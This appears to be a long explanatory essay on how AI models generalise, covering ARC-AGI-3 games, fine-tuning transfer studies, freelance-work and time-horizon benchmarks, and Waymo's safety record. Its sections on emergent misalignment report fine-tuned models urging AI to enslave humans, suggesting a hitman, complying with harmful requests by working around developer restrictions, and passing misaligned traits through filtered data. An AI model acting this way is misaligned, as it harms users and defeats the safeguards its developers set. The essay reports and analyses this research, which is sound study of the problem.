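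Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule this explanation out. But Astra also did well on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules that other researchers published in August 2026, a few weeks before Astra's release. In one game, the player asks whether strings of letters satisfy an unknown rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort without a special harness. Training on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, which uses coloured grids, would prepare a model less directly for these text games.

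Higher spending explains little of the improvement. Testing Astra in OpenAI's harness cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 a game, whereas people received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. But the standard harness cost more and gave worse results, because a model that doesn't understand a game wastes many actions on it. The most expensive run in that harness cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. On the first grid puzzles, by contrast, o3 scored 12 percentage points higher when a hundred times as much was spent on it.

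The most likely explanation is that frontier models became much better at working out unfamiliar rules, and that better memory then raised their scores close to full marks. Training on similar games may also have contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### What the organisers expected

In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably take over a type of task only if the pretraining data contained enough knowledge of the subject and answers could be checked automatically. They thought human reasoning was not tied to knowledge in this way. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to expose this difference, because its games require almost no knowledge.

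Astra's result counts against at least the strict form of the January view. One could defend that view by assuming that Astra had trained on many similar games, or that its training covered general methods, such as trying one action at a time, writing down the result and testing a rule before relying on it. The second defence is plausible, but accepting it means giving up most of the sceptical claim, because such methods can be used on tasks outside the training data.

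The organisers made a more specific prediction, that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they could complete the games. This remains true of programs that search by brute force, but not of frontier models. These tend either to misunderstand a game altogether or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people, as ARC Prize acknowledged in September.

Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI.

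### What the games leave out

In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, every level has a definite goal, and the designers meant a person to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes. So a program that has correctly predicted the result of every move so far is likely to keep working, at least until a new mechanic appears. In a business or a hospital, an unexpected result may be due to chance, a mistake in the records or an unreported change, and a single wrong prediction isn't enough to tell which. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that each game is closer to what they call a logic system than to a complex system.

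The games also test novelty in only one format, a coloured grid. A model that learns 55 unfamiliar games can find hidden rules on such a grid, but this is little evidence of how well it would negotiate a contract or do paid freelance work.

Larger worlds are still difficult. MazeBench, a test from July 2026, has 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to find, and the player has to discover the rules that its lifts, springs and sheets of ice follow. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Astra found 23 gems in 20,673 actions with OpenAI's coding harness and 33 in 27,819 actions with the researchers' own. The 50 best human players found a median of 29 gems and played for an average of 37 hours. Astra did about as well as these players, but even with the researchers' harness it missed two-thirds of the gems.

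The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Counting actions may be of little use there, because the designers will have to recognise good answers they did not think of themselves.

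## What narrow training changes elsewhere

Another way to study generalisation is to train a model further on one thing and measure how its other abilities change. If training a model on mathematics makes it better at chemistry, the model has learned something that the two subjects share.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, doubts that such gains spread far. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could do so well on hard tests yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

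Sutskever compared two students, one who practises contest programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He partly blamed reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses all the data there is, but for reinforcement learning developers have to choose the tasks, and he suspected that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want high scores.

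Sutskever found it plausible that evolution explains why people learn vision and movement faster than models do, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation, so he concluded that people may simply have a better way of learning. Experiments on models alone can't test that comparison, but they can test the prediction that heavy training on one kind of problem does little for others.

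### A card game with new rules

Developers can do this further training, called fine-tuning, with worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with rewards for the model's own attempts (reinforcement learning). Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images.

One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In further tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed.

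| Change at test time | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New words for directions (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning did better every time, but its gain on the new card values was small and depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. The gain was 6 points with ten checks and half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's answers were rambling and never earned a reward.

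Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure of supervised fine-tuning to prompts that always gave the same instructions. A model trained on such prompts can ignore the stated rule, much as Zhao and colleagues' models could ignore the name of the second operation. When Lin varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the examples, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning, even on harder problems with five cards instead of four. The first result therefore reflects the training data at least as much as the method.

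### Whether mathematics helps other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Many that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The researchers then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The supervised version learned from a larger model's solutions, and the reinforcement version received a reward for correct answers. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

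| Kind of test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

One planning test accounts for much of the gain in the middle row. The base model scored 10.7 on it, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required format, while both trained versions scored above 65. Without that test, supervised fine-tuning raised the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2. In the bottom row, the supervised model scored only 1.7 on questions about a conversation and 2.3 on spotting false statements. These low scores may also reflect badly formatted answers rather than lost ability.

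The supervised model's training may also have ended too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer. Over eight passes, scores on several other subjects first fell and then rose well above their starting point. Accuracy went from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming problems.

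Even training on worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the model's science score to 53% and its programming score to 44%, although the model became slightly worse at following instructions. The game contains no science, so the model presumably carried over a way of working, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little from the same kind of training and tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

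In most comparisons, reinforcement learning also has the advantage of training on more solutions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that it typically makes eight attempts at each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning gets one correct solution. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions did worse. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, it did as well or better, even though most of those solutions ended in a wrong answer.

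Hou and colleagues used another model to label the methods in these solutions and found 138, a few common and most rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and more successfully on questions outside mathematics. This is a version of the coverage effect, with methods instead of topics. It doesn't make reinforcement learning redundant, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained with it.

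Together these studies count against the strong form of Sutskever's prediction, since practice in one subject often did help with others. They also give little reason to single out reinforcement learning as the culprit. (It had no special advantage either in Tong and colleagues' experiments with routes.)

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

A program can check answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, but much of what people want from a model, such as advice or a well-written letter, cannot be checked this way. For these tasks, developers usually take the reward from a preference model, which predicts what people prefer.

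In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. They trained each version of Qwen3-4B, a small base model, on 5,000 prompts. The conversation score is the percentage of the model's replies that an AI judge preferred to a reference reply, adjusted for length.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
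|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on chat. More checkable problems didn't close the gap. A model that another group trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3. The judge and the preference model may share biases that people don't have, but chat training also scored higher on a second test that discounted length and formatting, by 77.0 to 62.8.

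This fits Sutskever's suspicion better than the results on mathematics and science do. A developer who trains mostly on tasks that are easy to score should expect smaller gains on other tasks.

In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, which is odd because chat training didn't involve checking answers. One explanation is that the preference model rewards good reasoning. Another is that the base model could already do the mathematics, and almost any sensible reward would have brought out that ability.

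### New abilities or better odds

Researchers test the second explanation by giving the base model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@64, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

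In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards. Before this training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts and solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so they were never far beyond it. The paper also found that much of the early gain came from learning the required format, though accuracy in one run rose from 30% to 41% when training continued well past an apparent plateau.

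*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that such training does not expand what a model can do. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may reflect a single problem. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found improvements on competition problems at every number of attempts up to 32.

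A stricter definition doesn't settle the matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives almost every possible text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the original would eventually write nearly any solution by luck.

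In practice, how often a model solves a problem matters more than whether it can ever solve it. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so 64 attempts give it only a 2% chance. If training on single steps raises the success rate of each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. The model could already get each step right sometimes, but to a user the ability is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new skills in roughly this way, by making solvable sub-tasks reliable enough to combine.

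This also suggests that the method should stall on problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that such a problem earns no reward, so the model learns nothing from it. The paper argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model past that limit.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Training can also transfer too much, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

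The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or hostile in ways the developers did not want. On selected questions that brought the effect out well, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

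In the controls, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the insecure code was identical, it can't explain the change alone. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intention the examples imply. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them for a class.

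The effect grew with model capability, from almost absent in weaker models to about 50% with GPT-4.1. This would be strange if a failure to generalise caused it. Resemblance to the training data still mattered, since the models gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for the cause inside an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and related to the character the model adopts. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, without any harmful training. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism in that model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)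 notes that the explanation remains contested, because researchers have tested rival accounts on different models and data. It also cites evidence that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control, while training on bad advice produces models that give more bad advice.

Some related findings are less robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment with risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with just 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared.

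### Harmless-looking data

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour elsewhere even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The models' views on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays then moved in the same direction as their training. Models with right-leaning training also became more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

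Fifty answers about workplace policy, which is ordinary business data, shifted a model's views almost as far as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. Every model except one trained on false claims about food safety scored within one point of the original on school mathematics, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the changes in the others.

An AI judge, which may itself be biased, scored most of these shifts, but the pattern also held on multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The size of the effect is less certain, as it was much smaller in Gemma-3, an open model. On an outside survey of political opinions, the score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

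Filtering the data for suspicious content may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences, which had no apparent connection to ethics, could still make another model misaligned.

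### Generalising widely and generalising as intended

These results involve two senses of "generalise". A model generalises widely if training on one task changes its behaviour on many others, and it generalises as intended if those changes are the ones its developers wanted. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning did neither, because it could not even adapt to new words for directions. The model trained on insecure code generalised very widely, but not in a way anyone wanted.

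Both can happen when the training data fit more than one rule. The 6,000 insecure answers fit at least two, "write flawed code" and "harm the user". More examples of flawed code would not distinguish between them, just as more odd-numbered houses could not show that the even-numbered ones had garages. Which rule the model learns depends on what pretraining has made easy to learn, and malicious characters appear in many stories. If the request includes a legitimate reason for the flawed code, a helpful character could also write it, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

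Ren and colleagues' mathematics training had both kinds of effect. It improved the models' performance in science and programming, but also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their written reasoning included justifications for complying, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Training on the same problems without the long reasoning did much less damage. The habit of working around obstacles in mathematics problems seems to have carried over to the developers' restrictions on harmful requests.

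Sutskever complains that skills spread too little. Better generalisation in his sense would not fix these cases and might make them worse, as the comparison between weaker and stronger models suggests. Developers therefore have to test a fine-tuned model on subjects that seem unrelated to its training.

Two easier precautions help only partly. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general material, which removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one. They also found that putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt often showed which way fine-tuning would shift it. But the same test with the insecure code produced no broad misalignment, so it would have missed the best-known case.

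## Performance across many kinds of work

Fine-tuning experiments measure the effects of one kind of training. Someone hoping to hand work to a model wants to know what share of a varied set of jobs the same system can do. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tries to measure this with freelance projects, most of which clients had paid for.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers the brief, the client's files and the finished work from a past project. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least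 as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet both criteria.

The judges agreed 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable. Almost every project failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers also audited every result marked as a success, which is a more useful safeguard. Memorised answers are unlikely to matter much, because 230 of the projects are private and web searches find none of the briefs.

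| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The scores up to July come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

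Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents. In July, Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar set-up, although its budget per project was $150 rather than $50 because its tokens cost more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the models.

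### What passes and what fails

A system could reach an automation rate of 41% by completing about two in five projects of every kind, or by completing all the audio, writing and web jobs and hardly any of the 3D ones. The first would show much broader ability, but the overall score would be the same, and the July results give no rates by category.

The agents of October 2025 were closer to the second description. Their few successes were mostly in making sound effects, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues also classified the faults in about 400 evaluations. Quality was poor in 46% of the results, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent (some had several faults). In one typical failure, the agent delivered an eight-second video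 when the client had ordered eight minutes. In another, a house looked different from one view to the next.

In many of these failures, the agent could not check its own work by looking or listening. A person who draws a house from two sides notices when a window is missing, but an agent that writes the drawing commands without a reliable view of the result may not.

Results from July were better but had the same weakness. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed would pass as finished work.

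The same organisation tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human rate, then tested it on two newer models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the bathroom trick, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and AI judges are weak at operating 3D software for the same reason that AI workers are.

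The index also overrepresents the kinds of work that models have done worst. Brand and Burnham point out that judges must be able to assess each result by eye or ear, which favours multimedia projects. The index leaves out tutoring, teamwork and any work that requires talking to a client. A score of 41% is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work a model could take over.

### Time horizons

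METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that an agent can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the results on many tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software and research tasks, β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

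In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this method to public scores on other tests. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent clicks and types in a desktop or website. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use.

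But computer use was improving about as fast as software. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling it is a delay of about two years. This estimate is rough, because for some tests METR had only an overall score and had to assume β. Later results suggest that the improvement continued. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gave both models a success rate of about 73% on OSWorld 2, a newer test of computer use. Because these are success rates rather than time horizons, they don't show how much of the gap remains.

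Newer time horizons for software tasks are also hard to interpret. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the scale is of little use for comparing the leading models of late 2026.

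METR gives other reasons for caution about its figures. The human times come from skilled people who were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new recruit two hours. A colleague who knew the code might be much faster. The tasks are also tidy, and a program can score them. Agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result. Here too, many failures are specific to particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

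In a January 2026 note, one of the main researchers at METR wrote that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with very few errors in the tasks themselves.

The method gives no horizon on the RLI, because success does not fall as projects get longer in human time. If anything, it rises slightly, so β is zero or negative. Transcribing recorded music can be quick for a professional, but the models tested in July could not do it, though they could produce in minutes some digital art or code that takes a person hours. METR found a similarly weak relation for questions about videos. The time a task takes a person is a good measure of its difficulty for a model within programming, but not across work in general.

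### Problems that nobody had solved

Freelance projects test a model on many kinds of work, but most of them are new only in their details. Research includes problems whose answers could not have been in the training data.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics in tests before its release in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz names both problems in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and one concerns the Hawking–Page transition, a switch between hot radiation and a black hole in a simplified model of space.

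According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by its release in September.

These cases can be read as generalisation far beyond the training data, because an open problem has no known solution for a model to reproduce. They refute the crudest sceptical view, that a model can only return what somebody has already written.

The rival reading is that mathematics, including the mathematics of theoretical physics, offers the best training conditions of any field. The theorem may be new, but many published proofs use the same methods, and developers can generate unlimited problems and check many of the answers automatically. Even very long proofs can be checked this way, since Fable 5.2 took only 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. Automatic checking also helps after training. If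 a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. If a model wrote good business strategies at the same rate, a person would have to read through the 3,000 attempts to find one, because no program can reliably check a strategy.

A list of solved problems also gives no success rate, because it leaves out the problems the models failed to solve. Fixed tests do give one, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But the people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so the test is a better measure of whether a model can solve hard problems than of whether it can find answers nobody knows.

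The two readings are compatible, because familiar methods can produce new results when combined in new ways. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, anyone who replies that the training data covered the methods gives up most of the sceptical claim. But that concession is about novelty within one field and implies little about breadth. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, failed at nearly four in five projects on the RLI.

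### Why ability is so uneven

Researchers have suggested several causes for this unevenness: missing context, poor perception, a lack of checkable rewards, and thin training data. Brand and Burnham's comparison of three tests of professional work helps to separate them. These were the best scores in February 2026:

| Test | Average human time | Typical result | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Documents and spreadsheets | 74% |
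| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Written answers | 30% |
| RLI | 29 hours | Images, video, 3D models | 4% |

GDPval is OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Its score is the share of a model's results that experts judged to be at least as good as a professional's. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law.

Missing context can't explain the bottom row, because the RLI's briefs and files contain everything needed for the project. It may partly explain the middle row. APEX-Agents places the relevant documents among unrelated ones, as in a real office, and models scored far lower on it than on GDPval, even though its tasks are shorter. But the gap may have other causes, because APEX-Agents tasks were also made harder with the help of language models, and the answers were graded differently.

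Context probably matters more in actual jobs than in any of these tests. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the models of 2025 did best on GDPval when the prompt spelled everything out, and less well in occupations that require inferring what is left unsaid. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a test with complete instructions would miss such a failure.

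Poor perception better explains the RLI results. It accounts for the vanished windows and the malformed bathroom, and scores rose during a period when models also got better at operating a computer by sight. METR cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on OSWorld, the earlier version of the computer-use test. But time horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read web pages as text and relied much less on vision, so something besides poor perception was holding them back.

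Another possible explanation is a lack of checkable rewards. As the METR researcher notes, developers can turn anything that a program can grade into training material, so models should be strongest where grading is easy. That matches their record in mathematics and software. It also fits the RLI, whose projects were hard to grade automatically, as the failed AI judge shows. But models reached 74% on GDPval even though no program can certify a good report or slide deck, so checkable rewards can't be the whole explanation. Rewards from preference models may also teach something, as Yin and colleagues found for conversation. Models also fail many tasks that can be checked. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable outcomes, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%.

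Thin training data is the hardest explanation to test, since outsiders can't inspect the data. It is plausible for 3D design, because the internet has many pictures of finished rings but fewer records of how someone built one step by step. But models also succeed at tasks their training data probably doesn't cover directly. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read input from the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. If training data explains this success, it must be data about programming in general.

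Mollick's other trials suggest what still goes wrong in the newest models. He asked for a website that would make a notoriously hard 1941 literature course enjoyable, and the first version was accurate but joyless. The model also wrote a research paper on company registration fees, which had a clever design but ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It usually fixed problems with the website within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself.

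These are one user's experiences, but as in the RLI failures, the agent misjudged its own finished work where no automatic check existed. Poor vision can't be the main reason for the website and the paper. The Center for AI Safety found that adding an AI critic improved results on the RLI, which also points to a problem with judgment. A human critic who named the faults without saying how to fix them would be a clearer test. If the automation rate then rose steeply, that would mean the models already had most of the skills for the work but couldn't tell when it was good enough.

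## Self-driving cars and robots

Driving is a single task that most people can learn in a few months, but one mistake can kill someone. For years, sceptics used it as their main example of a learned system failing in rare cases.

### The edge-case argument

Gary Marcus argued in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that a driverless car's performance depends on how closely the road resembles its training data. He was writing a week after California approved two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, to operate across San Francisco at all hours. He granted that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but said that edge cases remained and that safety still depended "too much on the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning".

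Engineers in the industry described much the same difficulty. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that getting machine learning to robustly handle situations with almost no examples was still an open research problem. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the one before. (Hutter's memorising learner would need far more data for each nine.) Karpathy thought self-driving was nowhere near finished.

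For a while, events favoured the sceptics. Uber sold its self-driving division, Apple shut down its car project, and General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. But Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept growing. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that Waymo's fleet is five times its earlier size and is spread over 15 metropolitan areas. Landgrebe and Smith had used central San Francisco as an example of a setting that machine learning could not handle, but by the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel.

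### Waymo's safety record

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury. Waymo has since extended the count to 271 million miles, up to the end of June, and the reduction is now 95%. These are the crash rates per million miles:

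| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Any injury: Waymo | Any injury: people | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Serious injury or death: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
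| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human rates come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Some districts have more crashes than others, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It raises the human rate for injury crashes overall, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the human rate for those may be slightly too low.

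The 95% reduction is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies it had about 3 when human drivers would have had 58. A fleet with a true average of nearly 9 could have only 3 by luck, but an average of 9 would still be a reduction of about 85%. San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 expected crashes, so the overall figure depends heavily on whether the human crash rate used for that city is right.

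The figure for all injuries is firmer, as it is based on about 180 crashes, compared with an expected 1,020 or so. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of their remaining injury crashes.

### Objections to the figures

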